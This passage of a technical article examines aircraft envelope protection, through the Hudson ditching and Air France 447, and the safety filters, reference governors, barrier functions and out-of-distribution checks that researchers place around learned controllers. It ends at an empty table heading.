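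The NTSB also states that the aircraft delivered the maximum performance for its weight and configuration at that time. That statement is hard to reconcile with about 3.5° of unused angle of attack, unless it means the maximum that the control law allowed. Using the remaining angle could have slowed the descent. The aircraft was sinking at 12.5 feet per second, and extra lift equal to 10% of its weight over the last two seconds would have halved that rate. In practice the gain would have been smaller, because the nose takes time to rise and a higher angle adds drag.

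The protection "inhibited the flare", the raising of the nose just before touchdown, as FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* states. But low speed was probably the larger problem, and the protection kept the aircraft from stalling. The manoeuvre was also extremely difficult. In later simulator runs, pilots who knew what was coming tried to meet the water on a path 0.5° below the horizontal, the angle assumed in the aircraft's certification. In 11 of 12 runs, the path was between 1.5° and 3.6° below the horizontal, compared with 3.4° in the accident.

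### Air France 447

Less than five months later, an Airbus A330 lost its stall protection in cruise. Air France 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet on the night of 31 May 2009, with 228 people aboard. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and the two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air, which the computers use to calculate airspeed. The BEA reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders.

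| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Events |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The left-hand airspeed display begins to fall from 275 to 60 knots, the aircraft enters alternate law, and the pilot flying pulls back |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds and mentions alternate law |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand display is correct again, at 223 knots |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, at an angle of attack of about 6°. The pilot flying selects full thrust and makes more nose-up inputs |
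| About 1 minute | The aircraft peaks near 38,000 feet, with its angle of attack at 16° |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain returns. The warning stops, with the angle of attack above 40° and the aircraft falling at 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The false airspeeds disconnected the autopilot and removed the angle-of-attack limit, but they did not themselves make the aircraft stall. The pilot flying then raised the nose to 11° within about ten seconds, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed. His colleague told him several times to descend, and he briefly lowered the nose, but he pulled back again when the stall warning returned.

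In normal law, the protection would have capped the angle of attack and stopped the automatic trim. In alternate law, the trim kept operating, and within about a minute the stabiliser moved from 3° to 13° nose-up, where it stayed until the end of the flight. A similar stabiliser movement had hampered the recovery at Perpignan.

The stall warning then became misleading. At very low measured speeds the computers treated the airspeed data as invalid, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot flying later pushed the stick forward, the angle of attack decreased, the speed readings became valid and the warning sounded again. A pilot who did not know the wing had stalled could easily have concluded that pushing forward was a mistake.

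At the last recorded moment, the nose was 16.2° above the horizon and the aircraft was descending at 10,912 feet per minute with a ground speed of 107 knots, so its path sloped down at about 45°. Ignoring wind, the angle of attack was about 61°, although the nose attitude alone would have suggested a climb.

### What the crew understood

The BEA found that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed with the procedure for it, did not identify the approach to the stall, and never diagnosed the stall. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilots mentioned neither the warning nor the buffeting that accompanied the stall, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Flight Safety Foundation suggests that they may have thought the warnings were false or taken the buffeting for a sign of flying too fast.

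One copilot mentioned the change of control law within seconds and read it out again from the display, but it is unclear whether either copilot understood that the aircraft could now stall. The captain's training record includes simulator sessions in alternate and direct law, recovery from a stall warning, and flight with unreliable airspeed. But he returned to the cockpit when the angle of attack was about to pass 40°, and he had not seen how the aircraft got into that state.

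### Do protections make pilots dependent?

The wider claim is that pilots who fly with a stall limit for years stop guarding against stalls. The same worry applies to learned controllers trained behind a safety filter. Air France 447 fits the claim about pilots but does not establish it. The BEA's list of events that led to the accident does not include reliance on the protections. AVweb reports a simpler explanation, that the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. That lack of practice is due more to the autopilot than to envelope protection, because conventional airliners also cruise on autopilot.

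Protections may contribute to an accident through habit, because a pilot who has practised pulling fully back to escape terrain in normal law may do the same under stress in alternate law. The full thrust and nose-up inputs on Air France 447 resemble that escape manoeuvre. But we can't tell from this why the pilot made them, and a startled pilot in a conventional aircraft might also have pulled back.

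A simulator experiment could separate these explanations. Pilots accustomed to hard limits and pilots accustomed to conventional controls would each face a sudden loss of airspeed in an aircraft without protections, and the experimenters would measure how soon each group lowered the nose. The pilots would have to be unaware of what was coming, so the escape tests that Rogers and his colleagues flew would not be suitable. Until there are such results, dependence remains a plausible hypothesis about the accident.

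Accident rates do limit how much harm dependence can have done overall, because they include crashes in alternate law. Suppose that protection prevents 0.054 fatal accidents per million flights, which is 90% of the third generation's recent rate, and that it drops out on one flight in 10,000. That second figure is only an illustration. Dependence would cancel the benefit only if it caused a fatal crash in

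0.054 × 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻⁴ = 5.4 × 10⁻⁴

of those flights, or about one in 1,850. Crews often cope well, as the Lufthansa crew did near Pamplona.

That crew, however, had chosen to enter alternate law and knew why they were in it. On Air France 447, ice caused the loss of the airspeed readings, the autopilot and the stall limit at once, and two surprised pilots had to fly by hand at an altitude where they had little practice. An average over all dropouts understates the danger of one like that. Crews therefore need to practice losing the protection unexpectedly, along with the failures likely to accompany it, as well as flying in alternate law when an instructor has announced it.

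## How are such guards placed around learned controllers?

A learned controller is usually a neural network that turns measurements into actions. Engineers often train it by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions in a simulator and is adjusted to collect more reward. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called its policy. It is difficult to prove how a large network will behave, so engineers often surround it with a simpler guard that they can analyse.

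### Where the guard sits

A guard can act on the reference if the network only sets targets for a conventional controller. For example, a network might choose an aircraft's bank angle while an ordinary autopilot moves the ailerons. A reference governor then works as before, because its model covers the autopilot and the aircraft, and the network only supplies the requested bank angle.

If the network moves the control surfaces directly, the guard has to act on the network's output. A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces it if it is unsafe, usually with the closest safe action.

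The guard can also be a switch. The network stays in control until its next action would lead to a state from which a simple backup controller could not keep the system safe. The backup then takes over. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system works similarly, with a pilot in place of the network.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to decide when to switch from the learned controller to a backup. An explicit guard compares the system's state with a boundary that engineers worked out in advance. An implicit guard simulates the backup controller forward at every step and checks whether the system would stay within its limits. The implicit version is easier to set up but needs more computation while running.

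### Why checking one step is not enough

Modares, Kiumarsi and Modares (2026), in *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning*, give a small example of the problem every such guard has to solve. A cart has position p and speed s, and an action u changes its speed:

p(t+1) = p(t) + s(t)

s(t+1) = s(t) + u(t)

Suppose a cart's position and speed must stay within ±1, and its control input u within ±0.5. The cart is at 0.5 with a speed of 0.4, and the controller proposes u = 0. The next position is 0.9, so a guard that checks only one step ahead accepts the action. The position after that is 1.3, outside the limit, whatever the controller does, because braking at 0.9 changes the speed first and the position a step later.

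Hamilton and colleagues' written definition of a safe set is flawed because it requires only that some action keeps the next state within the limits. A cart at 0 with a speed of 1 meets that condition, since its next position is exactly 1, but one step later it will be outside the limits, at 1.5 or beyond. A sound definition requires that some action keeps the next state in the safe set itself. The flaw probably did not affect their implicit guards, which simulate the backup over many steps.

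### The predictive safety filter

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed a filter that looks for a complete escape plan before it accepts an action. Given the network's proposal u_L, the basic version plans N actions u₀, u₁, … and solves

minimise ‖u_L − u₀‖

subject to, for each step i of the plan,

x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), x_i ∈ X, u_i ∈ U, (x_i, u_i) ∈ Z, and x_N ∈ S

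X and U are the sets of allowed states and actions. S is a set of states in which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Z contains the states and actions for which the model f is accurate, so the whole plan has to stay inside the model's validated region. The filter applies u₀, then plans again at the next step.

For the cart, let S be the set of states in which it is at rest within its limits. The position after two steps is 1.3 + u₀, which must not exceed 1, so u₀ can be at most −0.3. The filter therefore changes the proposed u₀ from 0 to −0.3. It brakes by another 0.1 at the next step, and the cart stops at 1.

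If the filter finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the last one and then hands over to the controller for S. A reference governor falls back on its previous command for the same reason. The predictive filter can accept more actions than a governor because it considers plans that vary over time, but it must solve a larger optimisation problem at every step.

The basic version assumes that the model is exact within Z. Wabersich and Zeilinger's full version uses a statistical model learned from data and tightens the limits to allow for the model's errors, so that the system stays safe with a chosen probability. Their *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) warns that even minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make the filter fail. It adds a second optimisation, which always has a solution because it penalises limit violations instead of forbidding them. This optimisation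 steers the system back to where the original filter works.

### Control barrier functions

A barrier function h(x) measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set and zero on the boundary. Nakano, Garone and Notomista (2026), in *Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility*, give the standard condition as

ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and it cannot shrink at all on the boundary. A filter picks the action closest to the network's proposal that satisfies this inequality. In discrete time, a common version is

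h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x(t))

with γ between 0 and 1, so the system may use up at most a fraction γ of its margin per step.

For the cart, one choice is h = 1 − p − s, the distance left to the limit after one step. It starts at 0.1. After an action u it becomes −0.3 − u, and with γ = 0.5 this must be at least 0.05, so u can be at most −0.35. The table compares the guards, assuming the network keeps outputting u = 0 and the backup controller brings the cart to rest as fast as it can.

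| Guard | First action applied | What the cart does |
|---|---|---|
| One-step check | 0 | Passes the limit at the second step |
| Predictive filter | −0.30 | Stops at 1 after two steps |
| Barrier filter | −0.35 | Approaches 1, halving the gap at each step |
| Switch to backup | −0.40 | Stops at 0.9 |

The barrier filter needs the least computation of the three working guards because it checks only one inequality. But this h works only at low speeds. With the cart at 0 and a speed of 0.9, h is again 0.1, but the inequality requires an action of −0.85 or less, and the brakes can deliver only −0.5. A valid control barrier function must leave at least one available action at every state in its safe set, and finding such a function is often the hard part. Researchers also train neural networks as barrier functions, and *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data*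 (2025) describes one trained to score familiar states as safer than unfamiliar ones.

Nakano and colleagues apply the barrier condition to the reference so that the guard always has an allowed action. Their barrier function measures the margin under a stable inner controller. This margin never shrinks while the reference is constant, so the guard can always satisfy the condition by not changing the reference. The method needs an inner controller that engineers can prove is stable, which is rarely possible with a neural network.

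### Two recent designs that use admissible sets

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A safety governor for learning explicit MPC controllers from data*, guard a network that imitates model predictive control. The network runs quickly, but its errors could break the limits. Their safety governor therefore also uses a simple linear controller with a command γ. At each step, the governor computes the linear controller's action for every γ for which the current state lies in the constraint-admissible set, and applies the action closest to the network's proposal.

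Whatever the network proposes, the applied action is one the linear controller could have taken under a safe command. The governor can also keep the previous γ at the next step. Mao and colleagues use this to prove that the system stays within its limits forever if it starts in the combined set. They assume nothing about the network, which could be badly trained, but they assume a linear system, a perfect model and no disturbances.

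In one example, the method took 1.20 seconds to run 50 steps, compared with 8.53 seconds for full predictive control with a ten-step horizon. However, it operates over a smaller region, close in size to that of predictive control with a three-step horizon. An earlier method, which projects the network's action onto a precomputed safe region, was about as fast, at 1.21 seconds.

In *Safe Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation via Combined Model and Learning-based Control* (Schperberg, Wang and Di Cairano, 2026), a four-legged robot with an arm helps a person carry a plank. A learned policy moves the legs. A conventional controller moves the arm in response to the forces the person applies, and a reference governor adjusts the arm's target position and force. In the team's comparison, the governor kept the arm within its position and velocity limits when the target changed suddenly, whereas the arm exceeded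 both limits without it.

The robot therefore combines a learned policy for the legs with a governor for the arm, but the governor does not guard the policy. If the legs stumble, keeping the arm within its admissible set will not prevent a fall. Schperberg and colleagues justify this division by noting that the arm is the part that touches people.

The researchers describe the governor as a safety guarantee, but that claim is too strong. To build the admissible set, they simulated the arm from a grid of starting states and references and discarded every combination that broke a limit. This does not prove that the states between grid points are safe. They also computed the set separately for each direction of movement, so it cannot account for how movement in one direction affects movement in another. NASA's simulated fighter lost control because of such an interaction, when a rapid roll raised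 its angle of attack.

### When the model comes from data

All these guards need a model, which for a complex system may have to be built from measurements. If the controller keeps re-estimating that model in flight, as in the October 2026 design by Oveissi and Goel, the governor's previous command is no longer a reliable fallback.

Suppose a governor has been holding the commanded angle of attack at 14°, under a 15° limit, and new data suggest that the aircraft settles 10% above the commanded angle. The old command would now lead to 15.4°. If the pilot is asking for 14.5°, a scalar governor can only choose commands between 14° and 14.5°, all of which are unsafe. Oveissi and Goel's wider search can reach the safe commands, which are below about 13.6°.

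Oveissi and Goel ran three simulations, none of an aircraft. In two of them, of an oscillator and a fluid equation, the governor at times had to choose the command with the smallest predicted violation, yet the simulated systems stayed within their limits. This suggests that the estimated model was too pessimistic at those moments. An estimate could just as easily be too optimistic, and the governor would then accept an unsafe command without warning.

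*Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty*, from November 2026, keeps the fallback by fixing the uncertainty in advance. Instead of estimating one model, it keeps every model M that could have produced the recorded data, given a bound w̄ on the disturbances:

|Y − MΦ| ≤ w̄ for every recorded value

Φ contains the recorded histories, and Y contains the outputs that followed them. The set of models includes the true system if the bound is right. The governor accepts a command only if every model in the set predicts outputs within the limits. Because the governor does not change the set during operation, a command it has accepted remains safe to hold.

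The paper tests this on a simulated system with one unknown parameter, whose true value is 0.333. Before any data, the parameter could lie between 0.125 and 0.75. Four recorded steps narrowed that range to 0.317 to 0.357, and twelve narrowed it to 0.317 to 0.350. With twelve steps of data, the governor could pass about 84% of a large requested change at once.

More data would not have raised this figure much. At one limit and time step the paper examines closely, the remaining uncertainty about the parameter used up only 0.00015 of the margin. Another 0.040, about 260 times as much, came from the way the governor adds up possible errors over several steps, which allows for combinations of errors that no single model could produce. Better prediction methods would therefore help this governor more than longer flight records.

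A fixed set of models cannot adapt to a change in the system, such as damage to a wing. Narrowing the set during operation would be safe in principle, because a command that is safe for all the models is also safe for any subset of them. The governor loses this safe fallback only when new data add a model outside the original set, as data from a damaged aircraft would.

### Does a learned controller come to depend on its guard?

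The evidence on whether pilots come to depend on protections is inconclusive, partly because nobody can retrain the same pilot without them. Researchers can train a learned controller both ways. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 controllers in simulation, some with guards and some without, then tested each one with a guard on and off.

The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to arrive at less than 0.2 metres per second. The guard enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres. In some runs, the controller also lost a little reward whenever the guard intervened. The table gives success rates for controllers trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and an implicit switching guard.

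| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success, guard on | Success, guard off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that learned controllers sometimes become dependent on the guard. Each row of their table averages ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and only some of the controllers in the same row became dependent. A penalty made dependence less likely but did not rule it out.

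A controller can rely on its guard to obey a limit even if it completes the task almost as often without it. In the 2D task, controllers trained with an explicit guard and no penalty docked successfully 85% of the time with the guard on and 83% with it off. However, the guard intervened in about 69% of steps when it was on, and the controllers broke the speed limit in about 67% of steps when it was off. Controllers trained with the same guard and a penalty broke the limit about once in 565 steps.

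Controllers trained with neither a guard nor a penalty for speeding broke the speed limit in about half of their steps, so the guard did not cause the speeding. A controller trained with a guard but no penalty has no reason to learn where the limit is, because it receives the reward for the corrected action whatever it proposed. Controllers trained with a penalty but no guard were among the best throughout the study.

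Another option is to record the guard's action as if the controller had chosen it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, recommends training the critic, the part that estimates future reward, on the action actually executed. Otherwise the critic attributes outcomes to actions that were never taken. But in Hamilton and colleagues' 2D docking task with an explicit guard, PPO controllers trained on corrected actions never docked. PPO is designed to learn from actions that its own policy chose, which probably explains part of the failure. On the pendulum, the same method worked well with SAC, which can also learn from actions that its policy did not choose.

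### Removing the filter or keeping it

More recent work confirms that a policy learns little from a filter alone. *CBF-RL* (2025) compares policies trained with a barrier filter, with a barrier term in the reward, with both, and with neither. The policy trained only with the filter did well while the filter was active but much worse without it. The policy trained with both could reach its goal without the filter. The team also ran policies trained this way on a humanoid robot.

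*Learning When to Act* (2026) tested training without the guard or its penalty. The paper's controllers also decide how long to wait before sending the next command, and longer waits are better. Without the guard and penalty, the average wait fell from 0.39 to 0.27 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.28 to 0.22 seconds on a quadrotor, and the quadrotor strayed about three times as far from its target. The experiment removed both at once, so it cannot show which mattered, but Hamilton and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty accounted for much of the difference.

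Other researchers treat the filter as a permanent part of the system. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind an idealised filter need not reduce the policy's final performance, provided that the same filter stays on afterwards. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots trained behind a filter to play a competitive game learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) likewise leaves safety out of the task reward and lets the policy adapt to the filter, which is also learned. Once the policy becomes safe, it stops producing examples of unsafe and nearly unsafe states, so the training keeps old ones to prevent the filter from forgetting them.

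Dependence on a filter is harmful only if the filter can fail. Filters need sensors and a model, and Air France 447 shows that a protection can drop out just when the controller's task is hardest. For a system that could lose its filter, the safer choice is to train with a penalty, keep the filter on in service, and test the policy with the filter off. The penalty can reduce performance. In the 2D docking task, it lowered the success rate with the implicit guard on from 92% to 73%.

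### Learned controllers in aircraft

The US Air Force has flown learned controllers on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft. In a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, learned controllers first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the learned controller off, but DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights. The aircraft also automatically disconnects the experimental system at preset limits and returns control to the safety pilot.

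This is backup switching, with a pilot and the F-16's ordinary flight controls as the backup. It let the team change the software quickly, altering more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over 21 test flights. An airliner or an uncrewed aircraft would need a backup that does not depend on a test pilot watching for trouble.

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks civil aircraft manufacturers to define an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the learned component should work. This is close to a validated region. In service, the aircraft must monitor the ranges and distribution of the component's inputs and alert the crew when the inputs leave the domain. The paper is non-binding guidance. It covers only models that stop learning before they enter service, which excludes controllers that re-estimate their models in flight. EASA left reinforcement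 learning to a later edition. The FAA's 2024 roadmap also separates systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in operation.

An alert keeps the aircraft safe only if someone or something can take over in time. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for run-time assurance, addresses this by pairing a complex function with a monitor and a simpler, trusted backup. Manufacturers can then focus their proof on the monitor, the switch and the backup, but they must still show that the monitor will act early enough for the backup to recover the aircraft.

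## Can a learned system be kept within its training distribution?

Stall protection on an Airbus acts on one measured quantity, the angle of attack, and test crews have found the value at which the wing stalls. Safety filters usually enforce limits of the same kind, such as a maximum position or speed. A learned controller has another limit that nobody has measured, the edge of its training distribution. Outside that distribution, the network may output almost anything, even when the system is well within its physical limits.

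### A boundary without a number

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, call a state s and action a in-distribution if

P(s, a) ≥ c

where P is the density of the training data and c is a threshold that the engineer chooses. Nothing physical happens at c. A low threshold gives the controller more room, and a high one keeps it closer to situations it has met often. The boundary also depends on how engineers record the state, since replacing a speed with its logarithm changes which states clear the threshold.

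Engineers have to estimate P from the data, which is feasible for a handful of measurements but much harder for a camera. A small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, and any dataset leaves almost all of the space of possible images empty. Kang and colleagues also concede that a controller can be wrong inside the region. Density is only an indirect measure of whether the controller works there.

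### Why a familiar next step is not enough

A system can be in a familiar state from which every path leads somewhere unfamiliar, just as a cart can be inside its limits but moving too fast to stop in time. Kang and colleagues construct an example, shown here for a guard that plans three steps ahead.

An agent starts at position 0 on a line. Each action is a whole number that is added to its position, and the reward equals the action, so moving right earns a positive reward. The training data contain single steps left from 0, −1 and −2, single steps right from 0, 1 and 2, and staying still at −3, each with probability 1/8. The remaining 1/8 is split evenly among 100 different actions at position 3, which have probability 1/800 each.

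A guard that requires a probability of at least 1/8 for the next three steps lets the agent go right. After the first step, the only familiar move is another step right, and at position 3 no action has a probability above 1/800. If the agent had gone left, it could have stayed at −3 forever, taking an action with a probability of 1/8 each time. A guard that checked four steps would have avoided this trap, but Kang and colleagues show how to build a similar trap for any finite horizon.

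### Lyapunov density models

Their solution is to score each action by the least familiar situation that will follow, assuming that the agent acts as well as possible from then on:

G(s₀, a₀) = min over future actions of [ max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(s_t, a_t) ]

G is ln 800 (about 6.7) for the first step right and ln 8 (about 2.1) for the first step left, so a guard that requires G to be at most ln 8 permits only the step left. After any state and action that meet such a limit, at least one next action also meets it. The permitted set serves the same purpose as a reference governor's constraint-admissible set, except that the fallback is some familiar action instead of the previous command.

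To compute G, the algorithm starts with −log P and repeatedly applies

G(s, a) ← max { −log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′) }

where s′ is the state that follows. In the example, three rounds carry the warning from position 3 back to position 0. For larger problems, Kang and colleagues train one neural network to estimate the density, another to represent G, and a third to find the action with the lowest G.

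The size of the region in which a system can be kept close to its training data depends on how the data were collected. Kang and colleagues consider a system that spirals outwards when left alone. With data from random actions, the set of states in which the system can stay at high data density is very small. With data from a noisy stabilising controller, the set covers most of the familiar region, because the data already include actions that keep the system there.

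The tests used a simulated one-legged hopper, a lunar lander, and a simulated patient who needs insulin. A planner chose actions using a learned model, with either the new guard, a plain density limit, a limit on disagreement among five models, or no guard. The new guard earned the highest average reward on all three tasks, but its performance depended heavily on its threshold. The hopper fell over when the threshold was low, and at a high threshold it stayed in familiar states by standing still, so it did not reach the target.

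The comparison somewhat favors the new guard because the planner looked only one step ahead, so the plain density limit was not tested with a longer horizon. For the hopper and the lander, the team also manually assigned a low density to points where an episode had ended early, for example in a fall, so the guard learned about failure as well as unfamiliarity.

### Barrier functions from safe demonstrations

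*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to camera images. One network, the encoder, compresses each image into a short list of numbers called a latent state. A second predicts how the latent state changes. A third serves as a barrier function, which should be positive on familiar states and negative elsewhere.

The team had only safe demonstrations, so it had to create the negative examples. It trained a model to imitate the demonstrators, picked actions to which this model assigned low probability, and predicted the state each would lead to after one step. It then trained the barrier network to score those states as negative and to satisfy the barrier condition along the demonstrations, so that the system could remain in the safe region. The filter can forbid a harmless state if demonstrators avoided the action leading to it only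 because they had no use for it.

In one simulation a robot crossed a room with an obstacle, and in the other a car drove round a corridor. The original controllers ignored obstacles and walls. The table shows the share of time spent in collision or, for the robot, outside the room. For the two rival filters, it shows the result at the best of three thresholds.

| Filter | Robot in room | Car in corridor |
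|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 81.0% |
| Limit on model disagreement | 42.9% | 78.6% |
| Limit on action density | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| In-distribution barrier function | 0.3% | 1.6% |

In the corridor, the barrier filter also changed the controller's commands much less than the density filter did, with a total intervention of 278 compared with 751. Part of the difference may come from the competing filters' fallback, which searched 200 random actions for an acceptable one and let the original command through if it found none.

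### Treating ignorance as a hazard

A filter that predicts the future with a learned model can fail because the model may be wrong where the filter needs it. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show this with a simulated car in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. Their world model, a network that predicts future latent states, was trained on data in which the car never drove into a certain forbidden zone. When the model predicted what would happen as the car entered the zone, the car jumped to a safe place in the next predicted frame. A filter that relied on this prediction would have let the car drive in.

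The imagined state after the jump looks perfectly familiar, so checking the predicted state cannot reveal the error. Seo and colleagues check the step that led to it. They train several networks to predict the next latent state, each as a probability distribution, and measure

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, a measure of spread. If the outcome is random but well understood, all the networks predict the same wide spread and u is zero. If each network is confident of a different outcome, u is large. The filter counts a step as a failure if u exceeds a threshold ε, just as it does a collision. It then uses reinforcement learning to work out from which states failure of either kind is unavoidable, and hands control to a backup policy before the system gets there.

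The team set the threshold ε using conformal prediction, which chooses thresholds from held-out data. The threshold matters as much here as it did for the hopper. In a test where all the training data were safe, the filter rejected 95% of unsafe states and accepted 93% of safe ones. With ε raised by 0.3, it rejected only 43% of unsafe states.

In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each row of the table covers 1,000 random starts.

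| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and u | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and a cruder uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The cruder measure does not separate uncertainty caused by randomness from uncertainty caused by a lack of data. The filter that used it had the fewest failures, but it often stopped the arm from finishing its task. Seo and colleagues also tested filters on a real robot arm playing Jenga. They replayed 50 sets of actions that had brought the tower down, and the filter that used the uncertainty measure u prevented more collapses than the one without it.

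### Can a detector recognise the unfamiliar?

All these methods depend on recognising unfamiliar inputs after seeing only familiar ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when this is possible in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given more and more training data, approaches the lowest error its class of models can achieve on each pairing of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

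If unfamiliar inputs can come from a distribution that overlaps the training distribution, no algorithm can learn to detect them in general. Even without overlap, detectors built from standard fully connected networks can do so only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are too many possible images for this to help much in practice. Detection is more feasible for narrower problems, such as spotting images whose content and style both differ clearly from the training set. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

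Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that the negative theoretical results are more pessimistic than practice warrants. The strict definition of learnability requires a single amount of data that suffices in every case. If the amount may vary with the case, several of the negative results become positive. But an engineer who does not know which case applies still cannot tell whether the data are sufficient.

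Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object on more practical grounds that many detectors don't test whether an input came from outside the training distribution. These detectors reuse a classifier and measure either how far the input's internal features are from those in training or how unsure the classifier is of its label. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats, so a standard distance-based detector ranked a dog as less familiar than an image from the trained categories only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

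Their larger tests gave similar results. Averaged across 14 networks, uncertainty-based detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Larger networks did better, but in a hard test even the largest had an error of over 5% that no detector using its features could remove.

Density models do not solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar values, since even a perfect one can do worse than a simple rule. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction, and ranks a random unfamiliar value as stranger than a random familiar one 85.5% of the time. A detector that flags only high values does so 92.1% of the time, although it is useless as a model of the data. It does better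 because it uses information about where the unfamiliar values lie, which the density model lacks.

Li and colleagues also object to ensembles like the one Seo and colleagues use, because as familiar data accumulate, the networks' predictions converge on all inputs, including those outside the training data.

### Learning from prediction errors

A robot can avoid part of this objection, because its guard only needs to check whether the model's predictions are correct, not which distribution an input came from. It can check each prediction a moment later, against the next camera image. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a filter that uses this feedback.

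At each step, the filter measures the prediction error, which is the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the new image. It uses recent errors to set a radius q around the next prediction, then evaluates the proposed action using the most dangerous latent state within that radius. If the model has been accurate, q is small and the filter rarely interferes.

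The radius adjusts itself through a number α_t, the share of errors that may exceed it:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ (α − miss)

where miss is 1 if the last error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With the paper's values of α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers α_t by 0.04, which widens the radius, and each hit raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is a miss. A separate cap, set from held-out data, stops the radius from growing until it includes impossible states.

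In one simulation, a car drove into a slippery zone that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement among the ensemble's networks stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed. The networks had all learned from the same data and made the same mistake, much as two frozen vanes gave the same wrong angle. The measured prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and with the new filter the car steered away from the obstacle.

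Cao and Bansal also tested their filter on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed failed attempts while feeding the world model out-of-date images, and their filter rescued twice as many attempts as the best rival. It took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but fast enough for the robot. However, it can respond only after a prediction has gone wrong, so it cannot prevent a failure caused by the first error.

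### What the encoder leaves out

A latent filter also cannot react to anything its encoder discards. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) demonstrate this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* with a simulated ball that a planner pushes through a maze containing a movable block. They compared three encoders by building a filter on each. They then made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other.

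| Filter's encoder | Pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Block collisions accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world model's own | 0% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The world model's, trained with safety labels as well | 10% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate, trained on safety labels alone | 86% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The block was visible in the images, but the world model's encoder did not retain information about it. The filter using that encoder compensated by rejecting many safe actions, yet it still accepted 15% of the pushes that would hit the block. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of its goals, but 37% of episodes ended against a wall. With a filter using the separate encoder, it reached just as many goals, and the share of episodes ending against a wall fell to 6%.

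Mootz and colleagues also propose a way to measure this weakness from recorded data. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and calculate the share of safe actions that fall in the same cell as an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all of these safe actions to avoid accepting any unsafe action in the data. The share was about 96% for the world model's own encoder and 45% for the separate one. A trained filter can make distinctions within a cell, but the separate encoder had the lowest share of the three and also gave the filter that refused the fewest safe actions. The results come from a single maze and world model.

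### What the guarantees cover

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
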